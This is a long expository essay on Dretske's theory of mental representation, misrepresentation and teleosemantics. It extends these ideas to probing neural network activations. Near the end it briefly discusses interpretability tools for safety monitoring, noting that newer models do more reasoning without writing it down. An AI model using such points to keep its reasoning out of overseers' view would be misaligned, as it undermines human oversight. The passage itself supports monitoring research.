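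Other philosophers have tried to explain why some deductions extend knowledge and others do not. *Knowability Relative to Information* develops a logic in which someone can know B on the basis of information A only if A's subject matter includes B's. One could then say that information about the animal's species is not about paint, which gives a reason for the difference that does not depend on a prior probability of 1. People often want a deduction to go through even when it leaves out part of the subject matter, as in the red barn case, and a logic of this kind allows that more easily than it allows new topics.

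Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that Dretske's account obeys closure after all, and that arguments to the contrary rely on the KK thesis, which says that knowing something requires knowing that one knows it. On this view, if scepticism is false, people can know a great deal about the world but cannot know that scepticism is false, and Dretske could have answered the sceptic just by denying the KK thesis. He would then avoid having to say that someone can know they have hands without knowing that they are not a handless brain in a vat. But a visitor who has only glanced at a zebra could then come to know, by deduction alone, that it is not a painted mule.

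## Telling representation from mere correlation

A visitor who mistakes a painted mule for a zebra has a false belief. No signal carried the information that the animal is a zebra, because it isn't one, so the belief cannot get its content from the information that caused it. In the last part of the 1981 book, Dretske tried to explain what makes a brain state a belief that something is a zebra, even when it is a mule.

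The sight of a real zebra carries the information that the animal is a zebra and, nested in that, the information that it has a heart. Someone can believe that the animal is a zebra without believing that it has a heart. Dretske therefore had to pick one content out of the many that a state carries, and then explain how later states of the same kind could keep that content when it was false.

### Analog and digital coding

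Dretske distinguished two ways of carrying information in order to pick out a single content. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. A photograph of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple in analog form, because it also carries information about the apple's colour and size. The statement "That is an apple" carries it in digital form, because it leaves out those details.

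Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 60°F to 75°F. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries 4 bits, and it carries the information that the room is above 67°F in analog form. A light that comes on whenever the room is above 67°F carries that same information in digital form, but it carries only 1 bit. Nobody can recover the exact temperature from the light because the other 3 bits are lost.

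Dretske thought that perceptual experience is analog and belief is digital. Someone who glances around a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, which Dretske cited, people who saw twelve letters for a twentieth of a second could name only four or five. But if a tone immediately afterwards indicated which row of four to report, they could name about three of its letters, whichever row it was, so they had evidently taken in more letters than they could report.

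On this view, recognising something requires discarding information. A program that recognises the letter A has to produce the same label for As of any size or colour, so it must discard their size and colour.

Requiring digital coding excludes many of the nested contents. If the most specific information a state carries about an animal is that it is a zebra, the state carries the information that the animal has a heart only in analog form. Dretske treated water and oxygen similarly. He added that a child who has learned to recognise water does not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen atoms, so the child has learned to respond to water and not to oxygen. But none of this allows for error, because a state that carries the information that something is water, in digital or analog form, occurs only if the thing is water.

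### Learning what a bird is

Dretske explained error by distinguishing a type of state from its tokens, the particular occasions on which it occurs. He compared brain states to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake and the place is dry. It means this because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. Nobody assigns such a role to brain states, but Dretske thought that they acquire one when a child learns a concept:

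1. A teacher shows the child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's answers.
2. The child develops a type of internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird, whatever the bird's colour or position.
3. That type of state now has the content that the thing is a bird, because this is the information it developed to carry.
4. Later, the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The state carries no such information this time, but it belongs to the same type and so has the same content, which is now false.

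How a child manages the second step was, as far as Dretske was concerned, "a miracle". His theory needed only the result.

### The disjunction problem

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argued that this explanation of error does not work because nothing marks the point at which a child stops learning a concept and starts merely using it. If the child is still learning when the aeroplane flies over, the aeroplane helps determine the state's content.

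Even a clearly marked end to the lessons would not help. If the teacher had held up a picture of an aeroplane during the lessons, the child would have said "bird" then too. The child's internal state seems to have been sensitive to birds or aeroplanes all along. In that case its content is "bird or aeroplane", and the child who says "bird" at an aeroplane is not mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor's paper gave it its best-known form. It arises for any theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a blow to the head can produce the state that dogs usually produce, such a theory implies that the state means "dog or blow to the head".

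The theory is supposed to explain how anyone has a concept in the first place, so it can't assume that the teacher already has one. The reply that the teacher would have corrected the child, and that lessons continue until the child stops making such mistakes, relies on this assumption. It implies that learning ends when the child's concept matches the teacher's.

Dretske could also say that only animals were relevant possibilities during the lessons, so the state did carry the information that something was a bird. But this reply makes the content too narrow. If robins and pigeons were the only birds in the lessons, the most specific information the state carried was that something was a robin or a pigeon, and calling an eagle a bird would be an error. To avoid this, Dretske would have to consider how the child responds to things that were not in the lessons, as he did with rust and air.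 But the child also says "bird" in response to aeroplanes, so the same test supports Fodor.

Fodor later proposed his own solution, asymmetric dependence. Aeroplanes produce the child's state only because birds do, whereas birds would still produce it if aeroplanes did not, so the state means "bird". This rules out "aeroplane" as the meaning, but birds produce the state only through the image they cast on the eye, so similar reasoning suggests that the state represents the image. The theory also applies only to an "intact" perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this presumably means someone whose senses and thinking function properly, so even Fodor seems to need a notion of proper function.

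### The function of indicating

Dretske had begun to use that notion himself in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), which defined a representational system as one "whose function it is to indicate" how things stand with something else. To indicate something is to carry information about it in his earlier sense, but without reference to what a receiver knows. A tachometer represents an engine's speed because its function is to indicate that speed.

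Things can have functions that they fail to perform. Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", as Feser (2010) describes it, uses the example of a broken doorbell. If the doorbell rings when nobody has pressed the button, the ringing does not indicate that someone has pressed it. People still count the ringing as meaning that, because that is what a doorbell has the function of indicating.

Dretske also separated what a representation is about from how it represents that thing. Suppose someone sees a bush and takes it for a crouching animal. The person's internal state wrongly represents the bush as an animal, but it is still about the bush because that is what it carries information about.

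People give doorbells their functions, so those functions can't explain how people have thoughts. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske's main source of functions that don't come from people was learning by reward, which he thought could recruit an internal state to control behaviour. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) illustrates this with a rat in a box where pressing a bar delivers food only while a light is on.

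Before training, some state C of the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but it has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. When the rat happens to press while C is present, it gets food, which strengthens the connection between C and pressing. Eventually C causes the rat to press, and it does so *because* it indicated that the light was on. On Dretske's account, C thereby acquires the function of indicating this. If a reflection later produces C while the light is off, C represents the light as being on, and the rat is wrong.

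This improves on the 1981 theory because what the state represents now depends on the successes that explain its connection to the word, rather than on everything that would have produced the state. If a child had said "bird" at an aeroplane, the child would have earned no praise, so aeroplanes do not help to explain why the state came to control the word.

However, Dretske still held that C indicates F only if F is certain given C. On his view, learning can select C for indicating F only if C already indicates F, so C could not have occurred without F while the rat was learning. Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this condition. Rats learn from signals that are only usually right, so it would be better to count C as indicating F if C makes F more probable and the error rate is low enough for pressing to be worthwhile. Dretske never developed such a version, although the graded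 measures of information would allow it.

### A bacterium's magnets

In 1986, Dretske looked for an error that did not depend on human purposes in bacteria that steer by the earth's magnetic field. Their magnets normally keep them away from oxygen-rich surface water, which kills them, but a bar magnet held nearby may make them swim up into it. Whether this apparent case of natural misrepresentation is a real one depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. The pattern of errors is different for a northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere, where following the field north leads upwards.

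| What the magnets have the function of indicating | With a bar magnet that points the bacterium upwards | After a move to the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of the magnetic field around the bacterium | Correct | Correct |
| The direction of the earth's magnetic north | Wrong | Correct |
| The direction of water with less oxygen | Wrong | Wrong |

Evolution does not seem to determine which description is right. The magnets helped the bacteria survive by indicating where there was less oxygen, which they did by indicating the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske concluded that the bacteria are not a clear case of error.

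Giving the bacterium a second detector would not be enough to make its response to a bar magnet an error. Suppose it could also find oxygen-poor water by swimming away from light, and that both detectors produced the same internal state. One could still describe the state's function as indicating "magnetic north or dimmer light". If "magnetic north" meant north in the field around the bacterium, a bar magnet would cause no error.

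Dretske's solution was to require that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A child who knows birds by sight can learn to recognise them by their song, and later by their footprints. There is no fixed list of sights and sounds that the child's state could have the function of indicating, so its function must be to indicate birds.

Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is complete at that point. Dretske might count everything the animal *could* have learned, but Loewer was unsure whether this would work. Slater also concluded in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning fails to explain how misrepresentation is possible.

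The length of the list may not matter. Even if the child only ever uses sight and song, both are on the list because they go with birds, which is a reason to say that the state represents birds. Karen Neander later built a similar idea into her theory. On her view, a visual system has the function of responding to light reflected from an object only as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so its states represent the object.

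Dretske's learning requirement would also imply that inborn senses represent nothing definite. In 1988 he stopped requiring learning for a state to have content at all, but still required it for content that explains behaviour. He then needed another way to explain why inborn senses represent objects rather than the light that reaches the eye.

### The light, the switch and the food

Stich argued that even though the rat in the box has learned something, it is still unclear what its state C represents. When the experimenter closes a switch, the light comes on and another switch connects the bar to the food. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed the switch, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Suppose someone disconnects the food but leaves the light working. The rat is then mistaken if C represents the availability of food, but not if C represents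 the light.

Stich's other example is a dog, Fido, whose owner beats him when drunk. The drunken owner fumbles with the lock, and Fido has learned to hide when he hears the sound. The state that makes him hide might represent the fumbling, the drunkenness or the coming beating, and Stich could not see how to use the notion of a function to decide between them.

The most common reply to such problems is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the function of the heart is to pump. This reply excludes side effects but does not help with the rat. The rat found the food by responding to the light, and the light mattered because it led to food, so both the light and the food help to explain the learning.

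Ruth Millikan and Neander place what a state represents at opposite ends of such chains. For Millikan, a state represents whatever had to be true for the mechanism that *uses* it to do its job. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped a bacterium only when there was less oxygen in that direction, so the magnets represent oxygen-poor water. Neander holds that a sensory state represents what the mechanism that *produces* it has the function of responding to. The magnets cannot respond to oxygen, so by her test, if it applies to bacteria at all, they represent something magnetic.

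Paul Pietroski gives an example that makes Millikan's choice look strange. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that produces a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy the experience and climb a hill every morning to see red things. This happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are fewer predators in that direction, even in kimu that have never met a predator and would walk up to one if it carried a red flag.

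Millikan accepts this result. She asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since being nutritious is not a visible property. This is a fair question about tortoises, but Neander's answer seems better for the kimu, because red explains which way they will walk. Avoiding predators explains why the kimu have survived, but it is not obvious that one content has to explain both their survival and the direction they walk.

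Stich found a similar problem in indication itself. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroy butterflies look the same but lack the monarch's poison. A bird's state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common. Viceroys become gradually rarer between these places, and Stich saw no principled point at which the content changes. One could count only the butterflies each bird has encountered, but then two birds that behave identically might have states with different contents because one once ate a viceroy.

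Bergman proposes accepting that some representations have no definite content, much as "bald" has no exact boundary, and argues that human beliefs need not be indefinite too. Accepting indefinite content seems reasonable for the bacterium, which cannot treat magnetic north and a lack of oxygen differently. A person in the rat's position could believe that the light is on and also that someone has disconnected the food. This requires separate states for the light and the food, which can affect the person's behavior differently.

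Theories based on functions may also allow too little error. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Our colour experiences would then all be mistaken in the same way every time. But if an experience reliably correlates with some property of surfaces, Dretske's theory tends to make that property its content, so the experience counts as correct. Mendelovici does not need to show that colours are unreal, because a theory of representation should not rule out the possibility in advance.

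### A creature without a history

Since functions come from history, a creature with no history has no functions. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that, by coincidence, particles collide and form an exact copy of him. This Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice nothing wrong. On Dretske's theory, when Swampman first looks at a zebra and says "zebra", he has no belief that it is a zebra, because none of his brain states has acquired the function of indicating anything.

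Dretske replied by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, a Toyota Tercel. The part that looks like a fuel gauge does not move when the amount of fuel changes. Nobody made this part to measure fuel, so it has not failed at anything, even though we may want to call it broken. He thought we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way.

This argument works better for the gauge than for Swampman. The copied gauge does not vary with the fuel, whereas Swampman's brain states would vary with what is in front of him and guide what he does. The car example shows that error requires a standard of correctness, but not that only history can supply one.

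Other defenders compare the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water and still not be water. Similarly, they argue, Swampman could seem to have beliefs and not have any, and we should choose the theory that best explains the beliefs of actual creatures. This is a good reason not to reject the theory because of Swampman alone. But it also means that the theory has to work for actual creatures, so its problems with rats and butterflies matter more.

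Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder. If Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing stripes, which is already a kind of representation. Dretske accepted that, on his theory, Swampman would have no conscious experiences. Later, though, if saying "zebra" keeps bringing Swampman success because one of his brain states indicates zebras, that state could acquire a function through learning.

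### Whether content does any work

Dretske wanted the content of beliefs to explain what people do. He had pointed out in 1984 that a picture of a black horse can cover a hole in a wall, but what it depicts is irrelevant, since a picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well. A brain state might be similar, because its electrical and chemical properties seem enough to move a muscle, whatever the state represents. *Explaining Behavior* had to answer this worry. *It Is What You Think* quotes a later comparison of Dretske's, in which content is as irrelevant to behaviour as the fact that a brick was made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

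His answer distinguishes two kinds of cause, which he illustrates with a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of doing something else. Similarly, C triggers the rat's pressing today through its electrical properties, but it has this effect because of what it indicated during training.

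According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics objected that Dretske had explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but not how content contributes to each particular movement. The paper argues that his approach can be extended to single cases.

Another difficulty is that during training, C indicated that the light was on but did not yet have the function of indicating it, because it acquired that function by coming to control the rat's bar-pressing. So the information C carried shaped the rat's behaviour, and C became a representation as a result. Dretske can accept this, because C now represents what it used to indicate, and its having indicated this still explains why the rat presses when the light comes on. But an exact copy of the rat with no history would press too, so the content seems to explain how the rat came to be the way it is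 rather than what it would do next.

### Where these theories stand

Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions, and informational versions use functions that involve carrying information or responding to causes. Heemskerk (2025) develops a recent version in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*. Heemskerk notes that cognitive scientists constantly talk about representations but have no explicit theory of what makes an internal state a representation, and that many philosophers hope to find an implicit theory in the scientists' work.

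Nicholas Shea's version combines the usual appeal to history with correlations that a system can exploit and success that holds up as circumstances vary. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, assesses whether this combination explains both why a state has the content it has and what we gain by calling it a representation. Philosophers also haven't agreed on how to decide whether a state represents the light or the food. Papic (2025) returned to the subject in a dissertation, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, nearly forty years after Dretske wrote about the bacterium.

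Training can also give functions to things that are not alive. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's approach to the lists of numbers a neural network learns to use for words. Mallory argues that these lists describe the contexts in which words appear. On that view, the list for "zebra" is about the words that tend to occur near "zebra", not striped animals.

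## Testing what a trained network's states carry

Before deciding whether a network's list of numbers for "zebra" is about animals or about words, one can ask what information it carries. Researchers usually investigate this by training a small model, or probe, to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. To look for parts of speech, for example, they would:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
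2. Run the network on these sentences and record the activation at one layer for each word.
3. Train the probe on some of the sentences to predict the label from the activation alone.
4. Score the probe on the remaining sentences.
5. Compare its score with baselines, such as always guessing the most common label, or a similar model that gets the text instead of the activation.

In Dretske's terms, the source is the word in its sentence, which could have been a noun or a verb. The signal is the activation, and the channel is the part of the network that computes it. The channel conditions are the network's weights (the numbers set by training), which stay fixed during the test, and the range of inputs the test sentences come from. The probe is the receiver. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this connection between probing and Dretske's theory to argue that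 language models meet his condition on representation. If a probe uses a vision system's activations to classify almost every input correctly as showing a cat or not, then the activations at least carry information about cats.

A probe learns about both the source and the channel from its training. It learns facts about the source, for example that nouns are common and that "the" is never a verb, which resemble k, the receiver's background knowledge. It also learns facts about the channel, such as how activations for nouns differ from activations for verbs. A high score could come mostly from what the probe learned about the source, so researchers need baselines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts the strict rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most common answer and a classifier that sees only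 the text.

### Why "does the state carry it?" is too easy a question

A layer that the network computes from its input cannot carry more information about the input than the input itself does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If T is a property, R is a signal and f is any computation on the signal, then

information f(R) carries about T ≤ information R carries about T

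A layer could carry less information than the prompt contains, because networks average and rescale numbers, and these operations can turn different lists of numbers into the same one. Many people therefore assumed that language models lose information about their prompts.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activations in a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind of language model. These models read text from left to right as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose one picks the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and trains the network for any finite number of steps by gradient descent, the standard method. Then, with probability 1, any two different prompts within the maximum length produce different activations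 at the last token. This means that the function from prompts to those activations is injective.

The proof treats the distance between the activations for two prompts as a function of the network's weights. The network's components are so smooth that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, which a random choice has probability zero of hitting. It isn't zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Since there are only finitely many prompts, random weights give every pair different activations with probability 1. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Exceptions have probability zero but are still possible. If someone deliberately gave two tokens the same starting vector,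 swapping them would not change the activation.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs.

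They also recovered the prompts from the activations. An activation depends only on its own token and those before it, so their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until the activation matches, then moves on to the second, and so on. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for a prompt of 20 tokens. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The algorithm needs the activations at every position, though the theorem implies that the last one alone determines the whole prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having only one correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently.

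The theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers, which computers do not have. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. Models at ordinary precision therefore seem to lose no information, although coarse enough rounding does lose some.

If an activation makes the prompt certain, then by the xerox principle it carries all the information that the prompt carries, including what language the prompt is in and whether it contains a prime number of commas. Since the activation carries information about every property of the prompt, finding that it does so for a particular property reveals nothing about the network. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is right when the probe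 reads the last activation and looks for a property that the prompt determines. An activation halfway through a prompt cannot depend on the words that follow, and no activation carries the information that it is raining outside the user's window unless the prompt does.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are nearly useless. Shannon's measure does not distinguish between these readers, so Xu and colleagues defined one that does:

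usable information from X about Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X)

Here V is the set of predictors available to the reader. Each predictor gives a probability for each possible label, and its score is −log2 of the probability it gave to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average score a predictor in V can achieve without seeing the signal X, and H_V(Y given X) is the lowest it can achieve when it sees X. If V contains every possible predictor, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X) equals Shannon's transmitted information.

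Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, each of which is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, independently of the other. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is on.

| A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and A and B together determine it, so the pair carries 1 bit about the label. Either unit alone carries no information about the label, because the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given that unit's value.

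A logistic linear probe computes a score, w₁A + w₂B + c, and converts it into a probability that the label is 1, which rises with the score. The scores for the two rows labelled 1 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for the two rows labelled 0. The probe therefore cannot raise the total score for one label without raising the total for the other equally. It does best by giving a probability of 1/2 for every row, for an average log loss of 1 bit. A probe that ignores A and B can also achieve 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

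A probe with a hidden layer can compute a third unit, C, that is on only when A and B are both on. Then A + B − 2C is 1 when the label is 1, and 0 otherwise. The probe can therefore give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Accuracy can be misleading here. A linear probe that answers 1 unless both units are off gets three of the four rows right, for an accuracy of 75%. The usable information is still 0 bits, because any confidence that improves the probe's score on those three rows worsens its score on the fourth by at least as much.

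If the network's next layer computes C, even a linear probe can use the full bit there. That layer carries no more information than the one before, but more of it is usable. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from vision. The signals leaving the retina carry information about what object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them before a simple decoder could identify the object.

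Usable information can decrease from one layer to the next. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well linear probes could identify the input token at each layer of several models. The probes' success fell, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. Since a layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost, the information was presumably still there before the recovery, in a form that was harder to read. The rule that a probe must beat a classifier with access to the text makes sense for the same reason. The activation cannot carry more information than the text does, so beating the text classifier can only show that the network has made the information easier to use.

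### Relative to a reader, but not a matter of opinion

Like information in Dretske's definition, usable information is relative to the receiver, since the same two units provide 0 bits to one reader and 1 bit to another. But both figures are provable and don't depend on anyone's opinion, which is the sense in which Dretske compared information to weight. The definition of usable information also avoids the circularity that Cohen and Meskin objected to, because it mentions only a set of predictors, which can be specified mathematically without referring to knowledge.

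The two kinds of relativity differ in what limits the receiver. The newcomer to the shell game lacks a fact, while a linear probe reading A and B is given all the facts but can't combine them. Dretske's definition ignores the probe's limitation because it gives a probability of 1 to whatever the signal guarantees, however hard that is to work out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same kind of limitation with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a short secret seed. Anyone with the seed can predict every digit, but a reader with realistic computing power and no seed can't distinguish a good generator's output from chance. The paper gives a formal definition of information that depends on the observer.

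Researchers still have to choose a type of probe to read the network's states, and this choice involves some of the pragmatic element that Dretske admitted in choosing channel conditions. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of language models that process speech, gives a good reason for choosing linear probes, which is that the model's last step, turning an activation into scores for possible next tokens, is itself linear. This bases the choice on the network rather than on the researcher's convenience. The reason is less convincing for middle layers, whose activations undergo further non-linear processing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

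### Control tasks and the argument over them

A powerful probe might learn to work out a property for itself. For example, a probe that had learned the rules of a board game could work out the position from activations that carried only the list of moves. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise, which is a related problem.

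Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech, with each label appearing roughly as often as in the real task. Every occurrence of "dog" might get label 10. Since the network had never encountered these labels, a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

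| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech but by more than 21 on the random labels. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer might do better because they can identify the word more easily, not because that layer has more to do with grammar. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy even on a layer with random weights.

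Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that there is no difference between a probe's learning the task and the activations' carrying the information. A probe's predictions give a lower limit on the information carried:

information carried ≥ entropy of the labels − the probe's average score in bits

A better probe brings this limit closer to the true amount, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. They also questioned why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

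The baseline was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of its context. In English, the parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's activations carried at least 3.38 bits about the parts of speech. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in just five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven, by up to 0.55 bits in English.

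In Turkish, BERT scored 0.13 bits lower than fastText on parts of speech. But BERT's activations cannot carry less total information than fastText's if, as Pimentel and colleagues assumed, each activation is unique and so identifies its word. They attributed the result to the difficulty of learning to extract the information with limited training data. They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, though they noted that Xu and colleagues might already have provided one.

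Pimentel and colleagues were right that selectivity does not measure how much information an activation carries. But their argument implies that this amount is uninteresting, because the original sentence carries the same amount. The Turkish result suggests that in practice they too measured what a particular probe could use. Control tasks are still a helpful check on the receiver, although they show only that a probe *could* have memorised a lot, not that it did on the real task.

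### What the words alone would allow

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations for their names. The probes accounted for about 88–91% of the variation in location, and Gurnee and Tegmark took this kind of result as evidence that the model had learned the ingredients of a model of the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which record only what other words each word tends to appear with. These accounted for 50–59% of the variation in location and 42–57% of the variation in the years in which historical figures died.

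Two places with the same name have the same fixed word vector, so Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These matched Pythia-2.8B, one of the smaller language models, on location and Llama-2-7B on year of death. The language models' advantage over word vectors came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. All the methods were poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Word vectors could also often identify which of twelve emotions a character in a story was feeling, even though the writer had instructions never to name the emotion.

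A place name identifies a place, so for a reader who knows geography, any activation that identifies the name "Lyon" carries the information that the place is at about 46° north. How much geography the reader has to supply is what matters. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the locations of places that were not in the probes' training data, so the probes can't just have memorised each location. The activations must represent nearby places in similar ways. Barenholtz's results show that patterns in which words occur together already provide much of this structure, so successful decoding is not enough to show that a network has built anything like a map.

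Other probes do better than classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three aspects of the answer right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three text-only classifiers. This is good evidence that the network made the information easier to use, at least compared with those classifiers.

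A usable property can still account for very little of the variation in a network's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined a speech network that researchers had tuned to identify speakers. Probes could detect speech sounds in its top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the activations.

### When the inputs change

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last column uses the probability the model gave its answer instead of a probe.

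| Data for training the probe | Probe on a middle layer | Attention-based probe | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

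The two probes look equally good when the training and test data come from the same dataset. When the test data differ more from the training data, one probe is much weaker than the model's own probability and the other is worse than chance. For longer answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less.

Stacey and colleagues trained new linear probes on each dataset, and these could still predict which answers were correct, so the activations still carried that information. But the relation between activations and correctness had changed, just as the relation between the altimeter's reading and the altitude changes with the weather. Testing a probe on more data from the same dataset is like checking the altimeter only on days with the same air pressure.

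But an altimeter's reading carries no information about whether the weather has changed, whereas an activation that determines the prompt also carries information about what kind of input it is. In principle, a better probe could detect a change in the kind of input and allow for it. These probes therefore fail because their training limits what information they can use, even though the activations carry the information they need.

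Smaller changes don't always cause such failures. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together, then tested it, without retraining, on new vocabulary, new distracting text and different amounts of interference. In all six models, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did under each change.

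## Testing whether a network represents what its states carry

A successful probe shows that an activation carries usable information, but people who monitor AI systems want to know what a system takes to be true. In 2026 Anthropic shifted its interpretability team away from trying to explain whole networks and towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives as one reason that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is a weaker check. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

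Suppose a tool translates an activation into the sentence "the user's first language is probably Russian". Since the activation determines the prompt, it carries all the information the prompt carries about the user's language. Someone monitoring the network also needs to know whether the network acts on this information, and whether the network could have got the user's language wrong.

### Harding's conditions

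Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property of the input:

- **Information:** the activation carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activation could get the property wrong.

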